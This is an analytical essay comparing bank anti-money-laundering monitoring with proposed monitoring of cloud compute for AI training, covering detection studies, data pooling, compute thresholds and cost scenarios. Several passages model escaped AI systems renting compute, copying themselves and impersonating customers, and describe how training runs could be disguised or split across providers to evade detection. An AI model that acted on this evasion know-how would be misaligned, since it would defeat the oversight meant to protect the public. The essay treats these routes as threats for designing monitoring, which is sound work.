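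### Who would pay for compute monitoring?

Nobody has measured the cost of monitoring compute, so any forecast is an inference from banking and from the way providers do business.

Large providers could easily absorb the cost of checking their largest customers. A developer might spend $50 million on a single training run. If checking that developer cost as much as the most expensive SAR in GAO's study, nearly $18,000, the provider would spend less than 0.04 per cent of what the customer paid. For a customer who spends $6,000 a year, the highest identity-check cost that GAO found, $44 per new account, would take 0.7 per cent of the revenue, but one $800 investigation would take 13 per cent and could eliminate the profit. A search for escaped AI systems among small accounts could therefore make many of those accounts unprofitable.

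Monitoring would probably burden small providers more than large ones, as it does small banks, because much of the cost doesn't depend on size. Suppose a provider needs $5 million a year for a compliance team and software to classify workloads. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. Some small providers might leave the market or sell to larger ones. They could share the expense by buying the service from a specialist. Exempting them would also save money, but anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring would then know which providers to use.

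A cautious provider would have reason to drop customers who bring in little money and are hard to check, including some lawful ones:

- **Universities**, where hundreds of researchers and students from many countries may share one account. A provider could also mistake their climate models for training runs.
- **Start-ups**, which have no track record, may have investors who are hard to trace, and can suddenly need ten times as many chips.
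- **Foreign customers**, whose ownership takes longer to verify. The November 2026 licensing rule already gives data centres a reason to be wary of some of them.
- **Hospitals and others with confidential data**, if they use services that prevent the provider from seeing what they run.

The largest AI developers would be unlikely to lose access to computing power because they bring in the most revenue, but they are also the customers most able to train a dangerous model. Monitoring could therefore cause a university laboratory to lose access while the main source of risk remains.

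Governments could reduce this effect by paying for some of the checks. A public body could verify a university once and issue a credential that every provider accepts, so that no single provider would need to recover the cost from a small account. Providers could also charge hard-to-check customers a published fee, as the credit union did with its money services businesses. A start-up might find the fee expensive, but it would still have access to chips. If the law required providers to count the customers they refused or dropped, and to give the reasons, regulators could see who was losing access without relying on the providers' later recollections.

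## Do machine learning and shared data make monitoring work better?

Machine learning can reduce the number of cases that bank staff have to check, and pooled data can reveal schemes that no single bank could see. The gains are smaller when researchers change only one thing at a time. The best-documented tests measured how well software matched a bank's past reports or caught simulated criminals, so they don't show how much real laundering it would find.

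### From fixed rules to ranked cases

The 90 per cent rule at Harbour Tile's bank flags an account that quickly passes on 91 per cent of a large payment, even if its owner has run the same business for twenty years, but not a week-old account that passes on 89 per cent. Banks add rules to catch more schemes, but each new rule produces its own false alerts. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, call keeping the rules up to date and deciding how much weight each deserves "a Sisyphean task".

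A machine-learning model combines many facts about each payment into a single score. Engineers train it on past payments with known outcomes to find which combinations of facts went with which outcome. Analysts can then start with the highest scores and stop when the remaining cases look too weak or they run out of time.

Engineers can also have the software look for unusual payments, which doesn't require data on past outcomes. Most research has taken this approach because banks have so little data with known outcomes, according to *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021). But launderers try to make their payments look ordinary, which makes this approach less effective. The same paper cites a 2010 study with real outcomes, in which the software found 52 per cent of the suspicious cases and flagged 5 per cent of the innocent ones. At those rates,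 a million payments that included 500 laundering ones would produce 260 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones.

### A test on a Norwegian bank's records

Jullum and colleagues worked with DNB, Norway's largest bank. DNB's rules produced alerts, staff dismissed most of them after a simple check, and experienced investigators decided which of the remaining cases to report. The training data came from April 2014 to June 2016 and included:

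- 603 transactions that the bank had reported to the authorities;
- 1,036 that it had investigated but not reported;
- 12,746 alerts that it had dismissed at the first check;
- 13,782 randomly chosen payments that had not triggered an alert.

The model used about 1,100 facts about each payment, including its size and currency, how long the people involved had been customers, their transactions over the previous two months, and whether their earlier payments had led to alerts or reports. The algorithm builds many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Together the trees estimate the probability that the bank would report the payment.

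The researchers tested the model on 4,967 payments from the second half of 2016. The bank's staff had checked 2,557 of these and reported 147. If they had worked down the model's list instead, they would have found 95 per cent of the 147 after about 1,565 checks. Jullum and colleagues put the reduction in checks at 36 per cent, after allowing for the few reports the model missed. If the target had been 80 per cent of the reports, the reduction would have been 51 per cent. Even on the model's list, about nine in ten checks would not have led to a report.

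The saving might not carry over to everyday use. Almost half of the test payments were ordinary ones that had triggered no alert, but in a real bank nearly all payments are like that. The researchers expected slightly better results in practice, because ordinary payments are easy to tell from reported ones. But a model that scored every payment would send analysts some that the rules had not flagged. If it gave a high score to only 1 per cent of a million ordinary payments, analysts would have 10,000 more cases to check.

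A bank could avoid this by using the model only to sort the alerts its rules had already produced, but the model was less accurate at this. Given one reported and one unreported payment, it ranked the reported one higher about 91 per cent of the time. That fell to 82 per cent when both payments had triggered alerts.

That 82 per cent fell to 71 when the researchers trained the model without the alerts and cases that the bank had not reported, as earlier studies had often done. Training only on reported and ordinary payments teaches a model little about how justified alerts differ from false ones. The researchers suggest that banks may leave out dismissed alerts because they don't store them. A compute provider could avoid this mistake by recording every alert it dismisses.

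Banks and their suppliers claim larger gains. HSBC said in 2023 that a system it had developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, with about 60 per cent fewer alerts. Both companies benefit from a good result, and HSBC's own staff again judged what counted as suspicious.

### The trap of learning from past reports

Because a bank rarely learns whether a suspect was guilty, Jullum and colleagues trained their model to predict what DNB would report. The 95 per cent in their result is therefore a share of past reports, and the share of laundering found could be far lower. Suppose 100 laundering payments pass through a bank. Its rules flag 40, and its analysts report 30 of those. A model that finds 95 per cent of the reported payments finds 28 or 29 of the 100.

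Laundering payments that the rules missed are also labelled "ordinary" in the training data. If one payment in 2,000 is laundering, only about seven of the 13,782 ordinary payments in the Norwegian data were wrongly labelled. The more serious problem is that schemes the bank has never reported are missing from the examples of what to look for. TD Bank did not monitor most of its domestic transfers, so a model trained on its reports would have learned that such transfers rarely lead to a report.

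Defensive filing adds a different error. If a bank reports weak cases to satisfy its examiners, a model trained on those reports learns to find more weak cases. The model may also keep flagging the same customers, since a customer's earlier alerts and reports count towards the next score. That helps if the earlier suspicion was right, but an honest importer with an unusual business could face repeated reviews because of one week of transactions that looked suspicious.

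A language model that reviews alerts in place of a junior analyst would have the same limitation. The bank could measure how often the model agrees with its analysts, but not how often the analysts are right. The model would still be useful if it made review cheaper. One community bank in GAO's study spent about $5 on each alert. If each alert cost a few cents to review, that bank could afford to lower its thresholds and look at many more payments.

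To detect laundering that its own alerts miss, a bank needs to train its software on examples that did not come from those alerts, such as confirmed cases from the police or a random sample of payments that it investigates thoroughly. A compute provider that trained its software only on customers it had already banned would also need examples from outside that group.

### Pooling data in Project Aurora

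Harbour Tile's bank saw $48,000 arrive and leave for accounts at three other banks. If all three accounts then sent the money to one person, the pattern would be clear to anyone who could see all the payments. None of the four banks can see them all, and each of the other three sees one modest sum come in and go out.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested how much sharing payment data would help detect money laundering. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* used artificial data because no comparably large set of real payment data has every launderer labelled. According to a summary in BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts. The researchers planted laundering schemes in which money spreads out through layers of accounts and comes together again. They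 then compared software given one institution's payments, one country's, or all of them.

The best-performing software was a graph neural network, a model that takes account of who pays whom as well as the details of each payment. The project's headline result is that pooling detected three times as many launderers and produced 80 per cent fewer false positives. But that result compares a learned model on pooled data with fixed rules at separate institutions, so it combines two improvements. The project's other figures allow a rough separation:

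| Monitoring | Launderers detected | False positives compared with separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each institution alone | up to 25% | (baseline) |
| Learned models, each institution alone | more than 50% | about 40% fewer |
| Learned model, data pooled across borders | about 75% | about 80% fewer |

Learned models doubled detection without any data sharing, and pooling data then raised it by at most 50%. Pooling had a larger effect on false positives. For every 100 false positives that separate rules produced, learned models produced about 60 when kept separate and about 20 with pooled data.

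The bottom row includes measures to protect customers' privacy. The researchers first tried homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but the payment data was too large for it. They then encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment records. This may still not satisfy the law, because someone with the key could link an encrypted record to a person.

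They also tested federated learning, in which each institution trains the model on its own payments and shares the resulting adjustments to the model, but no payment data. This detected slightly less than 70 per cent of the launderers, but reduced false positives by only 40 per cent, about the same as separate learned models. Sharing the adjustments helped the models detect more launderers, but each institution still saw only its own part of a scheme.

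All these figures depend on how realistic the simulated criminals were. Every scheme lasted at most 14 days, whereas a real launderer could leave the money in an account for a month. No data was missing, and the researchers assumed that launderers would not change their methods. The BIS called the project a proof of concept and launched a second phase to build on it (BIS, 2023).

### What pooling adds on its own

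*Project Hertha*, a later experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, isolated the effect of shared data by using the same kind of machine-learning model throughout. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million payments over a year, and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The banks could see everything about their own customers. The payment system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account numbers. Every version of the model flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of accounts, so a version that found more launderers also flagged fewer innocent people.

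| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Schemes absent from the training data | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| Overall | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The shared view helped the banks find 12 per cent more illicit accounts, much less than the threefold gain in Project Aurora's headline. Most of the difference is probably because the banks in this experiment already had machine-learning models and good information about their customers. The shared view doubled accuracy for some complex schemes spread over many banks, but did little for simple schemes or those that mixed bank transfers with cash.

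The second row of the table also shows how much a model depends on past examples. The banks' detection rate fell from 52 to 33 per cent when the schemes were new to the model. Training on other schemes still helped, though. Using the payment system's data, the trained model found 31 per cent of the accounts in new schemes, compared with 5 per cent for software that only looked for unusual accounts.

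Banks in the experiment did best when they used the outcomes of past investigations to learn where the payment system's score was useful, rather than simply accepting that score or taking the higher of it and their own. In practice, they would also have to tell the payment system what became of the accounts it flagged. The BIS Innovation Hub describes the overall improvement as "material, but small". The experiment did not simulate business accounts, so the result is a weaker guide to front companies, or to compute providers, whose largest customers are businesses.

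### The Dutch banks' joint company

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to try pooling data on real payments. According to Computer Weekly, the Dutch banking association had studied the idea for six months and concluded that banks would detect criminal networks better by monitoring jointly than separately.

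Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) describes a plan for each bank to send its transactions to TMNL in encrypted form. TMNL would link them, look for suspicious networks and alert the banks involved in each one. Those banks would then investigate and decide whether to file a report. The banks would not see one another's data.

TMNL used coded identities and at first monitored only business customers, but its scale still alarmed critics. It collected data on payments above €100, according to Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire* (2024), an article by a firm that sells help to customers in trouble with their banks. PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority called the national approach a "banking dragnet". Birgit Snijder-Kuipers,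 a professor of compliance interviewed there, described a political choice between detecting more crime and better protecting citizens' privacy.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in May 2024, lets banks pool transaction data only on customers who are higher-risk or whose risk they need more information to judge, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*. TMNL, a coalition of Dutch banks, pooled data on customers at every level of risk. The Dutch finance minister also dropped a plan to write joint monitoring into national law. In July 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024). The new rules apply only from 10 July 2027, according to *European AML/CFT framework*,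 a page by the Dutch central bank (DNB).

The regulation protects many innocent customers, but it removes much of what makes pooling useful. In *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, Siegers, writing as TMNL's chief executive, says that TMNL looked for patterns no bank could see in isolation. Each account in such a pattern may look harmless, so a bank would have no reason to class its owner as higher-risk. TMNL seems never to have published a measurement of how much more it found than the banks would have found separately. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much detection Europe gave up for the extra privacy.

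Some cooperation remains possible. The consultancy Projective Group, in its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), expects the European package to create new openings for sharing data. In April 2024, Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a narrower scheme than the Dutch one, with six large banks. They may exchange information on a customer who shows several warning signs of particular crimes, such as the misuse of companies. This exposes the data of far fewer customers, but a bank has to notice the warning signs before it can share anything.

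### Two American channels

American law has separate channels for investigators to question banks and for banks to share information with one another. Investigators use section 314(a) requests, which begin with a named suspect. In fiscal 2025 the system included 13,887 financial institutions and 6,883 names. If every institution searched for every name, they made about 96 million checks, and only about one in 1,500 produced a match to report to the government.

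The second channel, section 314(b), lets registered institutions share information with one another to identify laundering or terrorist financing. Harbour Tile's bank could use it to ask the three receiving banks what happened to the $48,000. If the money went straight on to one person, the bank would have a much stronger case. If the accounts belonged to established tile manufacturers, it might not need to file a report.

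More than 7,200 institutions had registered, and about 1,690 mentioned such sharing in at least one suspicious activity report (SAR) in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. They mentioned it in about 65,480 SARs, or 1.4 per cent of the year's total. That share is low given that launderers routinely use several banks, but it understates the benefit of sharing, because a bank that uses shared information to clear an honest customer may not file a SAR.

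A 314(a) request locates the accounts of someone investigators already suspect. Investigators had used one in 14 of the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's awards in 2025. Sharing under 314(b) can reveal a suspect nobody has named yet, but it depends on bank employees making the effort to ask. Unlike TMNL, neither channel searches all payments for hidden networks.

### What compute providers could share

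Suppose a developer splits a training run equally among three cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. Each company sees only a third of the work. To detect the split, the companies would need to share only each large customer's verified owner and the number of chip-hours used, not the customer's code or data. They could also pool the names and payment details of customers they had banned, and descriptions of how those customers had disguised their jobs.

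American antitrust law could hinder this sharing because the providers compete with one another. A provider that learned how many chips a rival's customer was renting could use the information to win that customer over or to set its own prices. Egan and Heim point to a hopeful precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about threats would be unlikely to raise concerns. Congress could also pass a law to protect providers that share.

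The precedent fits a warning about a banned customer's stolen payment card better than it fits a list of how much each customer buys. The warning is much like one about a hacker, while the list is ordinary commercial information that competitors could misuse. Providers could reduce that risk by sending the figures to an independent body, which would add them up and contact the providers only when a customer's total crossed the threshold.

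Alternatively, two providers could use private set intersection, the cryptographic method that Egan and Heim suggest, to find the customers they share. Project Aurora's trouble with encrypted payment data would probably not recur, because a list of large compute customers is far smaller than a set of payment records. But many honest developers use two providers, so a match is only a reason to add up that customer's usage across both. The method would also find no match if the developer had rented through three front companies with different owners on paper.

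An investigation of a known suspect needs much less data. A government agency could ask every provider whether it had a particular customer, as investigators ask banks under section 314(a), and only providers with a match would reply. If 50 providers with 100,000 customers each sent the agency all their records, it would hold data on five million accounts. If it instead asked about one suspect who had accounts at nine of those providers, it would receive data on only those nine accounts.

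There is a similar debate in Europe about bank reports. HRIF.EU (2026), a campaign group for human rights in finance, argues that a bank's first report should explain a specific suspicion and contain only the information needed to understand it. The financial intelligence unit could then ask for the account history if it needed more. If compute monitoring worked this way, the provider would keep detailed usage records and hand them over only on request, and the state would have a smaller database to protect from thieves.

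Queries would be useful if an AI system escaped and its operators noticed. The operators might know which payment details it had used, which internet addresses it had connected to, or what files it had copied. Other providers could search for those traces even if the system had opened accounts under new names, but they would have to answer within hours, whereas banks have two weeks. If nobody noticed the escape, there would be no suspect to ask about, and a provider would have to detect the system from its own records.

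## Where does the comparison between money and compute fail?

Monitoring compute should be easier than monitoring bank transactions if it covers a few hundred very large customers, and much harder if it has to find an escaped AI system among millions of ordinary jobs. Money and compute differ in six ways that affect this forecast, and some of these differences make monitoring easier only for the large customers.

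### Hundreds of customers instead of millions

The nineteen banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey considered about 2.4 million of their customers high-risk. A scheme for monitoring frontier training would cover far fewer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment and how many companies train at the largest scale.

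The number of models can differ from the number of customers, because one developer may train several models and a customer can use 10²⁶ operations over a few years without training a large model. But even with a few hundred customers, providers could know each one. A regulator could do without alerts and have somebody review every customer once a year, which no bank could do.

This advantage depends on each account belonging to a separate customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that a single actor may be coordinating many apparently unrelated cloud customers. A provider would then have to compare accounts with one another as well as review each one. Software can easily compare the roughly 125,000 pairs among 500 accounts, but a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs.

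### Finding out whether an alert is right

Harbour Tile's bank can't see whether the $48,000 came from a crime, because any crime would have happened before the money arrived. An invoice would explain the payment, but the owner could have forged it.

Much of the evidence about a training run is inside the provider's own building. Suppose a customer says its 5,000 chips are answering questions from the public, but the chips exchange almost no data with the internet. The provider can ask to see the service working. If the customer refuses, the provider can ask for the code or the logs and make further access to the chips depend on getting them.

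Heim and colleagues note that a provider can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Confidential computing would block that inspection. If the technology matures, a provider could offer it on a large scale only to customers who use it to prove such details.

The provider has less of an advantage in establishing who authorised a job. A stolen copy of a model runs on the same chips as a licensed copy and produces the same traffic. As with dirty money, the theft happened earlier and elsewhere. An escaped AI system could also answer the provider's emails, perhaps more convincingly than many human customers. The provider would need evidence that the system couldn't write for itself, such as a visit to the customer's premises or confirmation from the model's developer that it had licensed the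 copy.

Alerts about large training runs should therefore be easier to settle than alerts about laundering. Alerts about unauthorised copies may be just as hard.

### When one missed case outweighs the others

The harm from money laundering is spread across many separate crimes, so a bank that stops half of it does roughly half the good it could. Some misuse of compute is similar. The November 2026 licensing rule, for example, would achieve part of its purpose if it kept Chinese companies from renting half the chips they otherwise would. But one AI system that nobody could bring back under control might do more damage than all the other violations combined.

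Suppose that 100 violations a year would each do $1 million of damage, and that monitoring stops a random 90 per cent of them. It prevents about $90 million of damage a year, give or take a few million. Suppose that one of the 100 would instead do $10 billion of damage. Monitoring still prevents 90 per cent of the damage on average, but in about one year in ten it misses the large case and prevents at most 1 per cent of that year's damage.

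Random detection is also an optimistic assumption, because the people or systems behind the worst case may be the best at hiding it. If monitoring caught 90 per cent of the small cases but had a 30 per cent chance of catching the large one, it would stop 89 of the 100 cases on average but prevent only about 31 per cent of the damage. A regulator that knew only the overall detection rate could badly overestimate how well the scheme protected people.

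Banks also look for rare cases of great harm, since a small payment can finance a terrorist attack. Finding such cases might be the main purpose of compute monitoring. A scheme would then need a higher detection rate, but it would also be worth reviewing many more false alerts than it is for laundering.

### Minutes instead of weeks

A bank normally has 30 days from detection to file a SAR, and investigators may find the report useful years later. Large training runs are slow enough for a similar timetable. By the earlier calculation, a customer with 20,000 H100s would take 176 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a provider could usually spend 30 days investigating and still stop the run.

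A finished model can be copied quickly. Transferring one terabyte of model files over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. An escaped system could have copies at several providers before anyone opened the first alert, and old records would help only after it had spread.

A provider has one advantage over a bank. A bank loses control of money once a payment has left, but a rented chip stays in the data centre, where the provider can switch it off. But to switch it off in time, the provider would have to act on weak evidence. Shutting down the wrong customer could interrupt a hospital's service, whereas a mistaken suspicious activity report seldom affects an honest customer. The provider could begin with a milder measure, such as delaying unusually large outgoing data transfers while a person checks the account.

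Time makes little difference to the comparison for training runs, but a report filed on a bank's timetable would almost certainly arrive too late to warn anyone about an escaped AI system.

### Almost no past cases

Past bank reports and court cases show what many laundering schemes look like, although they are a poor guide to the schemes banks miss. Compute providers have almost no comparable records of dangerous training runs or escaped AI systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where experts can calculate risks from historical data and known kinds of failure.

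A few years without a detected case would be weak evidence of safety. If escaped systems rented compute once a year on average, at random times, there would be a 5 per cent chance of three years without a case. If monitoring detected only half of the cases, the chance of three years without an alert about a real case would be 22 per cent.

Providers can partly make up for this lack by running their own tests. A provider can train a model and record the power draw, knowing what the job was, whereas a bank can't launder money to see what it looks like. Simulating the power draw costs even less than running a test. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the electricity use of data centres whose operators claimed to be running only finished models. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, and their software searched for the resulting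 rhythm in the power draw. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one could evade the software. A full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the strongest version of that method, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale training, this method required about two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

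These are much better odds than banks have. If five of 1,000 workloads were training runs in disguise, a day of monitoring at those rates would catch about four of them and raise about one false alarm. The study also includes false alarm rates of the kind Ansari could not find in April 2026. But the power data was simulated, and the software had to distinguish training from running finished models, not from climate modelling or other scientific work. Kimpson and colleagues also tested for training, whereas an escaped system might only run copies of itself.

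Lack of experience therefore makes compute monitoring less promising in its early years than bank monitoring is today. Providers could catch up fairly quickly on recognising types of job, but a realistic test of an escaped AI system would be harder to run because nobody knows how one would behave.

### Why a fixed threshold fails in two ways

Inflation has made the $10,000 threshold for cash reports stricter. The number of reports rose by about 62 per cent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, and GAO says inflation may have contributed. The extra reports are a burden, but the threshold still covers every cash transaction that would have been large enough to report in 1972. The Treasury could undo the effect of inflation just by multiplying the threshold by a price index.

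A threshold in operations also covers more customers over time, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed two thresholds:

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
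| Above 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

At the same time, better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the threshold also begins to miss models it was meant to cover. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If a capability needs *C* operations today, it will need

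*C* / 6ᵗ

operations after *t* years. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule requiring cloud providers to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations would already have missed most of these models.

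Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion about regulation. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

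McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. If they have made the same mistake about other developers, forecasts of how many models will exceed each threshold are too high. Fewer customers would then need review, but a larger number of capable models would fall below the thresholds and go unreviewed.

A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute, because small unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that one of them took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods would cut this to a third. Reproducing that model would then still take about 10²⁶ operations. If these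 guesses are right, the threshold may still cover the most capable models for a while.

Small developers may also benefit less from new algorithms than the sixfold figure implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs but more in large ones. In one made-up example, a new model design makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰.

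The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan uses such results to show how much the later stage, reinforcement learning, can add. A rule that counted only operations in the first stage would miss that gain.

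**Should the threshold go up or down?** The growing number of models is a reason to raise the compute threshold, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Researchers cited by Ansari recommended raising the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, while Anthropic recommends lowering the United States' threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times that threshold.

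Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. By the median forecast, it would also raise the number of models covered at the end of 2028 from 81 to 165.

A regulator could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, Kumar and Manning expect it to apply to a steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. That would keep the workload stable, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew. A model large enough to review this year might fall below the threshold in two years, even though it would be just as able to help someone make a weapon. Egan and Heim note that a higher threshold could become appropriate if society got better at managing the risks, but the size of the largest run doesn't measure that.

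Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the regulator lower the threshold whenever capability tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only to pick out models for closer examination, alongside other measures. Either approach could keep the scheme focused on capable models. But a cloud provider that knows only how many chip-hours were used can't test a model, so the developer or the government would have to do it. A compute threshold therefore needs much more upkeep than a cash threshold.

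### Two cases with assumed numbers

The effect of these differences depends on whom a scheme monitors. The following two cases use assumed inputs, since nobody has run either scheme.

In Case A, providers monitor 500 large customers, and their software flags 5 per cent of them each month. An analyst spends a full day on each alert.

500 × 0.05 = 25 reviews a month

That is 25 days of work, or slightly more than one full-time analyst can do. If one of the year's 300 alerts is right, precision is about 0.3 per cent, which is poor even by banking standards. The low precision matters little, because the analyst has time to question the customer and examine the records for every alert.

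In Case B, providers check 10 million ordinary jobs a day for signs of an escaped AI system. Their software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, and an analyst spends half an hour on each alert.

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 alerts a day

10,000 × 0.5 hours ÷ 8 hours = 625 analysts

The 625 analysts would have to be on duty every day of the year, so the providers would need to employ about 875 to cover weekends. If there is one real case a year and the software flags it, only one of that year's 3.65 million alerts would be correct.

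The results in each case are sensitive to a change in a single input. In Case A, a lower threshold might raise the number of customers from 500 to 5,000. In Case B, better software might reduce the share of jobs wrongly flagged from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent.

| | Alerts | Analysts needed | Alerts that are right, with one flagged real case a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 25 a month | about 1 | 1 in 300 |
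| Case A with 5,000 customers | 250 a month | about 12 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Case B | 10,000 a day | 625 | 1 in 3.65 million |
| Case B with 0.001% wrongly flagged | 100 a day | about 6 | 1 in 36,500 |

Case A remains affordable with ten times as many customers, but Case B becomes affordable only if the software makes a hundredth as many mistakes. Even then, almost every alert is false because what the software is looking for is so rare, as Bayes' rule implies.

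Reviewing the 3.65 million alerts in the original Case B at half an hour each would take about 1.8 million hours and cost $73 million at $40 an hour. That might still be worth paying to prevent a disaster. The larger problem is that a person would have to recognise the one real case. An analyst who reviews 16 alerts a day, 230 days a year, would come across it about once in a thousand years. Analysts who never see a real case are likely to start closing alerts by habit. Providers could mix in test cases to keep analysts attentive and measure how many they miss.

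The 0.1 per cent false alarm rate in Case B matches the rate Kimpson and colleagues achieved over a day, but their result doesn't show that such a rate is realistic here. They looked for a regular pattern that training produces. Software for Case B would have to find something much less well defined, in jobs of every kind.

### What Case A fails to see

Case A is cheap because it excludes almost all customers. It would miss capable models that take less compute to train than the threshold, and many models that people adapt from existing ones. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning (training an existing model further) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training. Someone who downloaded a capable model and removed its safeguards might never become a large customer.

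A developer could also stay out of the 500 by splitting its work among several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that this has become much more feasible because newer training methods need less communication between sites. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) says that sharing information between providers may not be enough to detect split training, because each provider must first recognise the training among its own jobs. Adding up each owner's chip-hours would avoid this problem, but providers would then have to review more customers who never train anything.

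If the 500 were mainly leading AI developers and their partners, most of the world's hardware might be unmonitored. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of all AI compute. Case A would also not cover a developer's own data centres.

An escaped system that rented a hundred chips would not appear in Case A. To look for it without hiring 875 analysts, providers would have to narrow Case B, for instance to new accounts renting chips that can run a large model. If these accounts ran one job in 1,000, the same error rate would produce about 10 alerts a day, which one analyst could review. But this check would miss a system that had taken over an old account.
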